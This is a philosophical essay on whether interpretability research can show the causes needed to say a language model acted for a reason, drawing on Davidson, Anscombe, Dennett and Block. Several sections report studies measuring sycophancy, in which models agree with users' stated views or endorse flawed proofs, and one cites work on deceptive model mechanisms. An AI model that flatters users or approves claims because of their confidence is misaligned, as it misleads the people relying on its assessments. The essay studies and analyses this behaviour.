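# Whether interpretability can supply the causes needed to attribute reasons to AI systems

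## What does it mean to say that an AI system acted for a reason?

A reason explanation accounts for an action by citing the considerations the agent acted on. People explain each other's actions this way, and they now explain the behavior of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in the same terms. They say that a model refused because the request was dangerous, or that it praised an essay because the author seemed anxious. Whether such statements can be true of a trained network in the same sense as they are true of a person depends partly on what it is to act for a reason, which is a question in the philosophy of action, and partly on what researchers can learn by examining the network's internal workings.

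### Reasons that favour, reasons that move, and facts that only explain

Take a man who hoovers his flat at seven in the morning, a case adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). The floor needs doing today and he will have no time later. That is a normative reason to hoover now: a consideration that counts in favour of the action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is a consideration on which the agent in fact acted, good or bad. Suppose the man also knows that the noise will annoy his inconsiderate neighbour. He might act on both considerations. He might also take himself to have both and act on only one, and then an onlooker with a complete list of what he had in mind still could not tell which one moved him. (The philosopher Donald Davidson built a famous argument that reasons are causes on cases of this shape.)

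Other facts explain the hoovering without being reasons of either kind. Perhaps the man woke at five and could not get back to sleep. That helps explain why he was hoovering at seven, but it did not favour hoovering and he did not act in the light of it. Or perhaps he misread his diary and his evening is free. The consideration that he would have no time later still moved him, but it did not favour hoovering, because it was false. In that case, the fact that he believed he would be busy explains his behaviour.

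*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of how people explain behaviour, describes "causal history of reason" explanations, which cite factors that led the agent to have certain reasons but are not themselves reasons. If the man grew up in a house where someone did the floors before breakfast, his upbringing is such a factor. Unlike explanations that cite the agent's own reasons, these do not presuppose that the agent is rational or has a point of view. Anyone who credits a system with a reason is therefore claiming more than that something influenced its behaviour.

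### A valid proof and a confident user

Suppose a user gives a language model a valid mathematical proof and says they are confident in it. The model replies that the proof is correct.

The validity of the proof is a strong normative reason for that reply. The user's confidence is a much weaker one, since people are often confident in bad proofs, but it could explain the reply just as well. Language models tend to shift their answers towards the view the user expresses, which researchers call sycophancy. Both explanations are consistent with the text of the conversation, so the text alone can't show which is true.

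The second candidate, sycophancy, is a serious one because it also occurs in mathematics. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from recent competitions so that the statements to prove were false, had experts check the changes, and gave the altered problems to the leading models of the time. The models often produced convincing but flawed proofs. Even the best performer, GPT-5, gave a sycophantic answer 29% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the result makes it hard to assume that a model's approval of a proof reflects its quality.

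Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, isolated the effect of the user's tone. They regard sycophancy as a causal notion by definition: to call a reply sycophantic is to claim that the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently had the user taken a different stance. They therefore kept each question fixed and changed only an added remark, which leaned towards a given answer or away from it with more or less certainty. Leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

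S = log₁₀ (P₊ / P₋),

where P₊ is the share of questions on which the model gives the answer when the user leans towards it, and P₋ the share when the user leans away. A score of zero means that the user's leaning makes no difference. A score of 1 means that the model gives the answer ten times as often when the user favours it.

On personal disputes from Reddit, where the model had to decide whether the poster was in the wrong, all six models had positive scores. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, meaning it gave the verdict roughly three times as often when the user pushed for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about a third more often. The effect generally grew with the certainty the user expressed, but on contested yes-or-no questions Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the user, most of all when the user sounded sure.

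These scores are averages over hundreds of questions, none of which involved assessing a proof. A model with a high score might still have approved this proof because it was valid, just as a man who enjoys annoying his neighbour might have cleaned his floor this morning only because he needed it clean.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, including the user's message, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A separate step then picks one token, and the program adds it to the text. This process repeats for each token in the reply.

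In each round, the model first turns every token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the lists by adding information from earlier tokens and the results of further calculation on each list. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. By the later layers, the list at the end of the user's message can carry information about the whole message, including the soundness of an inference and the user's tone, if the model has represented them. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a score for each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

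The layers transform the numbers according to the model's weights, which are also numbers, often billions of them. Activations change with every input, but the weights are set in training and stay fixed while the model answers. In training, the network predicts text, a program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats many times. Later stages reward replies that people, or other models standing in for people, rate highly. Nobody writes a rule for assessing proofs. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that models "learn their own strategies to solve problems" and that these strategies reach developers in a form they cannot read.

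Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a preprint by an independent researcher, describes this sequence as a causal chain in which the tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines the scores, and a selection step turns the scores into a token. Some systems always select the highest-scoring token, while others draw at random in proportion to the probabilities and so sometimes produce an unlikely one. If the model's scores strongly favoured "incorrect" but the draw produced "correct", neither the proof's validity nor the user's confidence would explain why that word came up despite its low score. Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for treating such an output as the one the model preferred. An explanation of the reply about the proof should therefore first explain why "correct" scored as highly as it did.

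### Two causal histories

The "causal history" of a model's reply can mean two things. The occasion history is the chain from input to output that produces that one reply, including the input tokens, the activations, the scores for possible next tokens and the draw that selects each token. The training history is the data, objectives and updates that gave the model its present dispositions. Both are causes of the reply, but training affects the reply only through the weights it produced.

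*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) uses a story to illustrate the mistake of explaining why an AI system performs a task when somebody has asked why it produced a particular output. Lucie's bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. When she asks why, the bank tells her how its programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, adjusting the weights until its scores came close to those of human assessors. This explains why SmartCredit scores creditworthiness at all, since the same program could have ended up guessing people's favourite films if it had been trained on other data, but it doesn't explain why Lucie got 550.

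So the bank shows her the calculation. About 100,000 numbers go in, pass through ten layers of 128 neurons each, with some 150,000 weighted connections between them, and 550 comes out. This history is correct and complete, but it doesn't help her. She wants to know whether the result was due to her low income, her late card payments in her twenties or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter, and the bank cannot translate the calculation into an answer of that form.

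The user with the proof is in much the same position. Suppose that during training the people rating replies tended to prefer agreeable ones. That would explain how the model came to be disposed to side with confident users. It would not show whether the disposition affected its reply on this occasion, because the same training may also have given the model some ability to check proofs. The occasion history must contain the answer, if there is one, but the user could not find it just by reading a printout of every activation.

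### Opening the network

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal causes that produce it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, emphasise underlying causal mechanisms rather than correlations between inputs and outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes it as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. None of these definitions mentions reasons, and the field's methods do not by themselves settle whether a mechanism can amount to a reason.

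Much of the work involves looking for features, which are patterns of activation that researchers take to stand for something, such as a city or a user's confidence. A feature might appear whenever a user sounds confident but have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers intervene by setting an input or an internal activation to a chosen value and observing what happens to the output.

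In a simple example, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The model answered "Austin", which it might have memorised without first identifying the state. But the researchers found that features for Texas were active as it produced the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, without changing the question, the output changed to "Sacramento", so the model had been using the intermediate step. More elaborate methods, such as patching and attribution graphs, also trace or alter what happens between input and output.

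Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) also applied interventions to agreement in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They gave models easy sums and simple factual questions, each with a user's claim about the answer. They counted agreement with a true claim as genuine, and agreement with a false claim as sycophantic if the model gave the right answer to a neutral question. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activations in cases without it from the average in cases with it, and treated the difference as a direction in activation space.

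In the early layers the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. Adding the sycophantic direction to the activations of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an openly available model, made it endorse more false claims but hardly affected its agreement with true ones. Replies that look the same can thus come from measurably different internal states. This does not settle the case of the proof, however, because Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted agreement by whether the claim was true. The proof is valid, so their rule counts the reply to the confident user as genuine agreement, whatever caused it. Their experiment does not distinguish a model that agrees because a claim is true from one that agrees with a true claim because the user made it.

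Interpretability also has practical limits. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. It also reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and many proofs are longer than that.

### Dividing the question

Whether interpretability could show that the model called the proof correct *because it was valid*, in the sense that matters for people, depends on at least three separate issues.

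Philosophers disagree about whether reasons have to be causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes as standard the theory that someone acts for a reason when the right mental states cause the action in the right way. On rival theories, a reason explanation makes an action intelligible by revealing the agent's goal, and having that goal does not consist in being in a state that causes anything. Most philosophers of action reject these rival theories. If they were correct, experiments on activations would be the wrong kind of evidence, and knowing exactly what caused a model's reply would not tell anyone the model's reason for it.

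If reasons are causes, attributing a reason to an AI system requires finding the cause. Ideally, researchers would find one feature that registers the proof's validity and another that registers the user's confidence, then intervene on each to see which raised the score of "correct". But both could contribute. The user's tone could also affect the model's assessment of the proof, as a colleague's assurance can make an argument look better. It is then unclear that validity alone or confidence alone was the reason.

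A cause of behaviour might not be a reason for it. An examiner might mark generously because she is tired, but tiredness is not her reason for the marks she gives. If an intervention showed that the user's confidence raised the score of "correct", that confidence might have affected the model as tiredness affects the examiner, or the model might have taken it into account, as evidence that the proof was sound or as a sign of what the user hoped to hear. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes these cases. Instrumentalists hold that it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states that represent the right things. Shkolnikov adds that, for a system to be an agent, the objective driving its behaviour must belong to the system itself and not merely to its prompt or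 training data, and knows of no experiment on deceptive behaviour that has shown a language model to meet this condition.

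## Why would a reason have to be a cause?

When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were sure that a reason for acting could not be a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of this debate, gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On the view then common, even the "because" in this sentence did not mean that the decision caused the kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn that view. Most philosophers now accept causalism, which holds that a reason explains an action only if having that reason caused the action. If causalism is right, someone who asks for a model's reason for calling a proof correct is asking at least partly about causes.

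### Wants, beliefs and descriptions

In the paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) starts from the idea that a reason explanation must tell us what about an action appealed to the agent, not just that it appealed. So whenever someone acts for a reason, he has what Davidson calls a pro attitude towards actions of some kind, and he believes that his action is of that kind. The term "pro attitude" is deliberately broad and covers desires, moral views, social conventions and passing urges. The agent doesn't have to think the action worth doing. For example, a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think it a good idea.

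Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together a primary reason. People rarely state both. Someone who says he is pulling weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn doesn't need to add that he thinks weeding will help.

A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. These are four descriptions of one action. His wanting the light on gives his reason for flipping the switch, but he had no reason for alerting the prowler. Davidson's first condition, C1, therefore requires an agent's primary reason for an action, under a given description, to consist of a pro attitude towards actions with some property and a belief that the action, under that description, has the property.

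His second condition, C2, is shorter: "A primary reason for an action is its cause."

### The argument from "because"

Davidson does not number the steps of his argument for C2, but they come to something like this:

1. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that reason being the one they acted on.
2. In such a case both reasons meet condition C1. Each shows something the agent could see in favour of the action.
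3. So something other than C1 separates them, and we express it by saying that the person acted *because* they had one reason and not because they had the other.
4. Causation would account for this "because", and we already understand causation from other cases.
5. Nobody has described another relation that would account for it.
6. So the reason on which a person acts is a cause of the action.

This is an argument to the best available account, and Davidson presents it as one. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, identifies the lack of any real alternative as the main support for C2. Davidson challenges his opponents to say, without appealing to causes, what separates the reason a person acted on from one they merely had. Anyone who could do so would refute premise 5.

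Premise 1 is hard to deny. Davidson imagines that you are poisoning Charles, and that you want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. You may believe you are acting from mercy and be wrong. For that to be possible, there must be a fact about why you acted, and a list of your motives doesn't supply it, since both motives are on the list.

The user's proof fits the same pattern. Suppose the model has states that work as wants and beliefs do. It might then have two primary reasons for replying that the proof is correct. One would be a pro attitude towards telling users the truth about their proofs, together with a belief that this reply does so. The other would be a pro attitude towards agreeing with users, together with a belief that this reply agrees. Both beliefs are true, and we can describe the same reply as an accurate assessment or as agreement with a confident person. On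 Davidson's argument, the first pair of attitude and belief would make truthfulness the model's reason by helping to cause the reply. If both pairs helped to cause it, the model acted on both reasons.

A primary reason contains a *belief* that the proof is valid. A model could hold that belief about an invalid proof, in which case it would act for the same kind of reason but be mistaken. So saying that the model approved the proof because it was valid describes the model's motive and also implies that the proof's validity had something to do with why the model believed it was valid.

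### Melden and the logical connection

Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, complains that Davidson dismissed a varied body of work all at once. Many of Davidson's opponents had published in a series that Davidson later called "small red books". They were suspicious of explaining human action on the model of natural science, but they disagreed about much else, and Sandis argues that the subject suffered when later writers forgot these opponents' distinctions. The opponents are remembered mainly for one argument, that the connection between a reason and an action is logical and so can't be causal.

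The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* attributes the central version of the argument to A. I. Melden (1961). Following Hume, Melden takes a cause and its effect to be logically independent. But a driver's intention to signal a turn is not logically independent of his intentionally signalling, since he wouldn't count as intentionally signalling without that intention. Melden concludes that the intention can't cause the signalling.

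Davidson replies that a logical connection between two descriptions doesn't stop the events they describe from being cause and effect, because causal relations hold between events however we describe them. An injury only counts as sunburn if exposure to the sun caused it, but the sun still causes sunburn. Similarly, if A caused B, we can call A "the cause of B". The sentence "The cause of B caused B" is then true by logic alone, but A still had to bring B about. Davidson adds that the logical connection is looser than Melden supposed. "I wanted to turn on the light" doesn't entail "I turned on the light", and a desire also shows itself in feelings and other actions, so we can't define it by the one action it explains.

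This reply defeats the objection. It doesn't show that reasons are causes, only that Melden hasn't shown they aren't.

Whether a cause explains its effect still depends on how we describe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives an example in which Jack's walking in the room and his stomping in the room are the same event, which woke Jill. Both phrases pick out the cause, but only "stomping" explains why she woke. Similarly, a list of activations and the phrase "registering that the proof is valid" might pick out the same event among those that led to a model's reply, but only the phrase would help someone who wanted to know the model's reason.

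Melden's positive account does badly against Davidson's challenge. Melden explains the driver's raised arm by redescribing it as a signal, which places it in a setting of roads, rules and expectations. Davidson agrees that a reason gives us a new description of the action. But suppose the driver is nearing a turn, knows he should signal, knows how, and raises his arm. He could still be waving to a friend. We can tell from the setting that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not whether he acted on it. Similarly, the user's question and the customs of mathematics let us understand the model's reply as an assessment of the proof, and would do so even if the user's tone alone had produced the reply.

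### Anscombe's question

Davidson also named Elizabeth Anscombe among his opponents. Singh argues in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* that her book *Intention* (1957) is incompatible with any causal theory, and that many philosophers wrongly treat it as a first attempt at Davidson's theory.

Anscombe holds that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense where a positive answer gives a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the agent didn't know he was doing the thing. Singh's example is a man who sprays his lawn with what he believes is weed killer but is actually grass killer. He is intentionally spraying his lawn, but he is not intentionally spraying it with grass killer. The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk a body sometimes gives on falling asleep, or when the answer merely gives evidence or a cause. It does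 apply when the answer is "no particular reason", just as "How much money is in your pocket?" applies to someone who has none.

Anscombe accepts that there are mental causes, which are what a person would report if asked what he saw, heard or felt that led up to the action. But she denies that motives are among them. In her view, when we say that someone acted from love of truth, we are interpreting what he did. When someone acts from revenge or gratitude, a past event is his reason, rather than merely a mental cause, because he thinks of the event as good or bad and of his own action as doing good or harm.

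On Singh's reconstruction, a consideration becomes the agent's motivating reason when she represents it as standing in a relation to the action that makes sense of the action from her point of view. This gives Anscombe an answer to Davidson's challenge, and it works where the agent sees the action in only one way. It helps less with Charles, the poisoner, who can see what he is doing as both a mercy and a convenience, each of which makes sense of it. If his sincere answer to "Why?" settles which was his reason, he can't be wrong about it, and it seems that he can. If his answer doesn't settle it, we still need to know what does. The problem would be worse with a language model, because it will produce a fluent answer to "Why?" whether or not that answer has anything to do with how it produced the reply it is explaining.

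### Purposes, counterfactuals and coincidence

Other critics try to meet the challenge by appealing to what the action was *for*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon do this, using the example of Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. She would not have eaten it if it weren't healthy, and she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, so she ate it for her health. Löhrer and Sehon hold that the purposive structure of her action makes these statements true, and that a causal relation between her mental states and her movements isn't needed to make them true.

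This test often works in practice, and Bhalla and Gligorić's test for sycophancy relies on the same idea. But it can fail. Suppose Mary ate the asparagus for her health but would have eaten it for the taste had it been unhealthy. Health was her reason, even though she would have eaten it either way. Davidson discusses similar cases in connection with free will, in which a person acts from his own wants and beliefs but something else would have caused him to do the same thing had they been missing. A model might likewise check a proof, find it valid and say so, even though the user's confidence would have led it to give the same reply if it had found a mistake.

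Some causalists, including Capraru in *Why are people often rational?*, nevertheless think the challenge has been met. Capraru considers Amelie, who has one reason to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol, and another, to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. George Wilson and Sehon can say that meeting Carol was the purpose of the trip. Carl Ginet can say that Amelie, as she travels, intends to meet Carol by travelling, and that an intention can accompany an action without causing it. Both answers distinguish the reason Amelie acted on from the one she didn't, without mentioning causes.

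Capraru therefore offers a different argument for causalism. People often do what they have reason to do. People with a reason to go to Chicago, for example, turn up there more often than people without one. This would be an enormous coincidence if their reasons didn't help to produce their actions. Wilson responds that it's a fundamental fact about agency that an agent with no objective in view won't even try. That may be true, but it restates the correlation without explaining it. Ginet's answer has a similar weakness. If Amelie's intention did nothing to get her to Chicago, we can learn from it what she hoped for from the trip, but it's hard to see how we can learn why she went.

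Capraru also points out that several theories define causation by what would happen if something changed. If Amelie's reason to see Carol were removed and nothing else changed, she would stay at home, even though she would still have her reason to see Steve. On those theories, this is enough to make her reason to see Carol a cause, whatever Wilson and Sehon call it.

Capraru distinguishes *basic* causalism, on which the reasons why we act cause our actions, from *essential* causalism, on which causing our actions is also what makes them the reasons why we act. The argument from coincidence primarily supports the basic version. That version would already let investigators of a model rule reasons out. If the model's registering of the proof's validity contributed nothing to its reply, validity was not its reason. To rule a reason in by finding a cause, investigators would need something closer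 to essential causalism, as well as evidence that the cause had worked in the right way.

### Can one decline the challenge?

In *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, D'Oro thinks that Davidson's opponents should not accept his terms. She had gone to a conference in Dublin. She cared about its theme, metaphilosophy, and had always wanted to see the city. When her partner Mark wonders which was her real reason, a causalist takes him to be asking what made her go. D'Oro takes him to be asking which rationale makes most sense of her going, given everything he knows about her. He can answer by comparing rationales, for example by considering whether she would have gone if the conference had been in Reading.

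D'Oro's causalist opponent asks how to choose between two rationales that make equally good sense. D'Oro concedes that there may be no answer, just as utilitarianism can't choose between two acts that produce equal happiness. In her view, bringing in causes at that point would be like settling a tied tennis set with a game of football.

The causalist's best reply uses Admiral Nelson, who went on deck at Trafalgar in full uniform and was shot. Historians have suggested that he wanted glory, couldn't face a scandal at home, or was reckless. But suppose he had briefly lost his memory, thought he was going for a walk in the park, and told nobody. No one could discover this, but it would still be the true explanation. If an explanation is correct only because it makes the best sense of the available facts, then there is no such hidden truth, and Nelson is like a fictional character whose author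 never decided on a motive.

In the dialogue, D'Oro's anti-causalist accepts that reasons may sometimes be indeterminate and asks why this should be a problem, since a person can go to Dublin for two reasons at once. But causes don't exclude each other either. Acting on both reasons is one thing, and there being no fact about which one a person acted on is another. D'Oro's position is consistent, but to hold it one has to give up the idea that the poisoner could be mistaken about his mercy in a way that nothing in his observable life would show. Applied to the reply about the proof, her method may give no verdict, since both rationales fit the conversation and a model's general record doesn't settle a single case. (Interpretivists, such as Daniel Dennett, defend a related view about beliefs and goals in general.)

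O'Brien (2018) disagrees with Davidson on fewer points. In *Action explanation and its presuppositions*, she argues that when the rational features of a person's mental states explain an action, their causal features are only presupposed. Someone who asks why Amelie went to Chicago may already assume that something in her mind caused her to go, and he learns from the answer "to meet Carol" what she saw in going. In a causal explanation, the causal features would have to help explain the action, so O'Brien concludes that reason explanations are not causal.

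A causalist could object that "to meet Carol, not Steve" does tell the questioner which state caused the traveller to go. But even if O'Brien is right that reason explanations are not themselves causal, O'Brien still holds that they presuppose causes, so she does not need to answer Davidson's challenge without them. If the wish to meet Carol played no part in the journey, that presupposition is false and "to meet Carol" is the wrong answer. Evidence about causes would therefore still bear on whether a reason explanation is true.

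### The climber who let go

Davidson never claimed that C1 and C2 together were enough for acting on a reason. In "Freedom to Act" (1973) he gave an example that has troubled causalists ever since. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The want and the belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. He has a primary reason for letting go, and it causes him to let go, but he doesn't let go *for* that reason, or even intentionally.

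This is a deviant causal chain, in which a reason causes the behaviour it favours, but not in a way that makes the behaviour an action done for that reason. The deviance can also occur later in the chain, outside the agent. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, but few people would say that he killed his enemy intentionally.

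A promising way to handle the pigs case is to require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. That doesn't help with the climber, because the causal chain goes wrong before his hand moves. Adding that his belief and desire must first make him want to loosen his hold doesn't help either. Davidson points out that we could then ask how they produced the new desire and how that desire opened his hand, and the answer to both questions could be nervousness.

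The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other proposals. Alfred Mele suggests that forming the intention must be the immediate cause of the action. Others require the behaviour to be sensitive to the circumstances. A man who lets go on purpose would open his hand differently if the rope were sticky, and would change what he was doing if he noticed the rope was latched to his hips. The nervous climber's grip would loosen without either adjustment. Harry Frankfurt holds that an agent must guide an action while performing it, so he thinks it is a mistake to look only at what happens before the movement.

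Davidson despaired of ever spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, accepts that reasons must be causes but thinks the phrase "in the right way" misleads people into looking for some local feature of the causal chain between the mental states and the action. On Stueber's view, a mental state counts as a reason only through its connections with the rest of what the person thinks and wants, so examining that chain alone could not be enough.

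A more modest response is to leave the details to science, as some philosophers do with perception. You see a tree only if it causes your experience in the right way, and we don't expect philosophers to describe the optic nerve. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents' is, and I think it partly does.

A causalist can still meet Davidson's challenge by saying that the reason Amelie didn't act on had no effect. But causalists can't yet say in general when a cause of behaviour is also the reason for it.

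### A deviant chain in a model

A language model could have a problem like the climber's. Suppose that valid proofs in the training data tended to be written in polished prose. The network might then have a feature for valid proofs that also activates a feature for good writing, which in turn triggers a stock opening of praise, "Yes, correct!" Detecting that the proof is valid would cause the model to call it correct, but only through praise triggered by the feature for good writing.

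If a researcher suppressed the validity feature, the score of "correct" would fall, which would show that the feature had helped to cause the reply. But the same thing would happen in a model that used the proof's validity to answer the question. The sensitivity requirement suggests how to tell the two models apart. If the user had asked, "Is there a mistake in this proof?", a model that took validity into account should answer "no", while the model with the stock compliment would still open with "yes". So the researcher would have to repeat the intervention with different questions and see whether validity pushes the model towards the right answer to each.

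The other repairs are harder to apply here. Looking for the immediate cause won't distinguish the two models, because the scores for the next token come immediately before every token, however those scores arose. A one-word verdict is too short to show guidance in Frankfurt's sense. A longer reply would look guided if the model registered the proof's validity and this went on to shape which steps it explained and which objections it answered. Even a model that passed every such test might lack beliefs, if its internal states don't represent the proof as a belief would.

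The example of the pigs also has a counterpart in systems that act on computers. A model with the goal of deleting a file might issue a faulty command, and the resulting error might start a clean-up program that deletes the file. The goal would have caused the deletion, but not in the way planned.

### A cause can exist without anyone knowing how it works

Causalism states what must be true for someone to have acted for a reason, not what anyone must know to say that they did. The causalist in D'Oro's dialogue insists on this distinction. Nelson's lapse of memory, for example, could have caused his walk on deck even if nobody could ever find out.

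Davidson had already made the converse point, that we can know a cause without knowing how it works. He is certain that a rock broke the window, because he saw it happen, but he knows no law that predicts which blows will break which windows. He thinks that whenever one event causes another, some law covers them, though perhaps in terms that nobody involved would recognise. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, it would be silly to look for a law linking events reported on those pages. The laws that cover reasons and actions may likewise be neurological, chemical or physical, and we don't need to know any of them to say that a neighbour left early because he was offended.

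People explained each other's actions in this way long before neuroscience. If Davidson is right, they were making causal claims, and they were often justified in making them. They could go by what the neighbour said, how he had behaved before, and what usually offends people. Most of us also know our own reasons without gathering evidence, though we sometimes get them wrong.

So causalism alone doesn't imply that we have to look inside an AI system before attributing a reason to it. That conclusion needs a longer argument:

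1. A model gave a reply for a certain reason only if its having that reason caused the reply.
2. Anyone who attributes the reason to the model therefore needs adequate grounds for thinking that the causal link existed.
3. For AI systems, nothing we can learn without examining their internals provides adequate grounds.
4. So anyone who attributes a reason to an AI system needs some knowledge of its internals.

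Davidson's argument supports premise 1. Premise 3 concerns evidence, so nothing in the philosophy of action establishes it. It might hold for some systems or questions and fail for others. To defend it, one would have to show that the grounds people use to attribute reasons to each other are missing or misleading in the case of a model, and that experiments on inputs can't make up for this. Bhalla and Gligorić measured how much a user's stance affects a model's answers without examining its activations. A user could run a small version of their test by resubmitting the proof without the confident remark, then submitting a flawed proof with it. Such tests may mislead when removing one influence lets another take its place, as with Mary's asparagus. Evidence from inside the network would add the most in those cases.

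Even if premise 3 is true, it doesn't require a complete account of the network. Someone might have good evidence that a model gave its reply because it registered that a proof was valid, and that this held across differently worded questions, without knowing how the model checks proofs. Davidson likewise could know that a rock broke a window without knowing the laws that predict which blows break which windows.

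## Can reasons be attributed from behaviour alone?

If a model's behaviour gave adequate grounds for attributing reasons to it, we wouldn't need to examine its internals to do so. The most direct argument that behaviour is enough comes from interpretivism, the view that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour. No further fact about the system's internals is required, so interpretivists don't treat behaviour as a clue to hidden beliefs.

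### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. The player could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and trace the electrical effects of his own move through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopelessly impractical. He could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed, but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. His best hope is the intentional stance, in which he assumes that the computer has certain information about the board and certain goals, such as checkmate, and works out the most rational move given both.

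At this point Dennett doesn't claim that the computer really has beliefs. A player who prefers to speak of "belief-analogues" will make the same predictions, and a repairman can switch to the physical stance without contradicting anyone.

Dennett (1991) goes further in *Real Patterns*. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but which physicists have good reason to take seriously. He explains what makes such things real with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. On this view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. Beliefs and desires are real in the same way, because they let us predict much of what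 people do without tracking every movement.

This makes beliefs less dependent on the interpreter than they first seemed, since a pattern can exist unnoticed. But it doesn't obviously help answer Davidson's challenge, which is to say, without appealing to causes, what distinguishes the reason someone acted on from one he merely had. Dennett allows that the same dots can have several efficient descriptions. "He poisoned Charles out of mercy" and "he poisoned Charles to get him out of the way" might fit the rest of the poisoner's life equally well, each with its own short list of exceptions. There would then be two patterns, and nothing in his behaviour would favour one over the other.

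List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies Dennett's method to AI but interprets its success differently. Dennett sometimes says that anything we can usefully predict from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. List finds this too interpretivist. He treats the stance's success as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The evidence counts only where treating the system as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. List therefore excludes thermostats and simple chess computers, whose behaviour we can explain just as well without mentioning goals. He thinks many AI systems that are more complex than these pass this test.

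List also asks whether an agent's intentions are "difference-making causes" of what it does. A voter's intention to vote "yes" is the difference-making cause of his raised arm if he wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and would raise it in similar circumstances with the intention. So List's account starts from Dennett's stance but ends with a causal condition. Requiring that the action wouldn't have happened otherwise is too strict, because it excludes some real reasons. Mary ate asparagus for her health but would otherwise have eaten it for the taste, so her case fails this requirement even though health was her reason.

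People also adopt the stance very easily. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people explain what a vehicle did in 14 traffic scenarios and 382 others rate the explanations. People referred to mental states as readily for self-driving cars as for human drivers, and raters liked an explanation better the more it seemed to cite a purpose. If an explanation in terms of goals satisfies its audience, that is therefore only weak evidence that the explanation is true.

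### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) contains the best-known argument that behaviour can't be enough. Suppose that programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, which is an enormous but finite number, and store them all in a machine. Each time a person types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a thesis he calls psychologism.

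If a confident user sends this machine a valid proof, it prints "Yes, that's correct", because a programmer once checked that proof and wrote that line. It also approves the proof if the user sounds hesitant, and it prints an objection if the proof is flawed. Nothing in the machine assesses a proof, and validity was the programmer's reason for writing the approvals. Yet every experiment on the machine's inputs would suggest that it approves proofs because they are valid.

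Interpretivists often reply that no such machine could exist. If a conversation of 100 words allowed just ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that converses this well must work out its replies in a way that needs less storage. Block accepts that his machine is impossible in practice, but he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and an imaginary case is enough to refute a definition. The reply is a much better defence of List, who only needs behaviour to be good evidence in the actual world.

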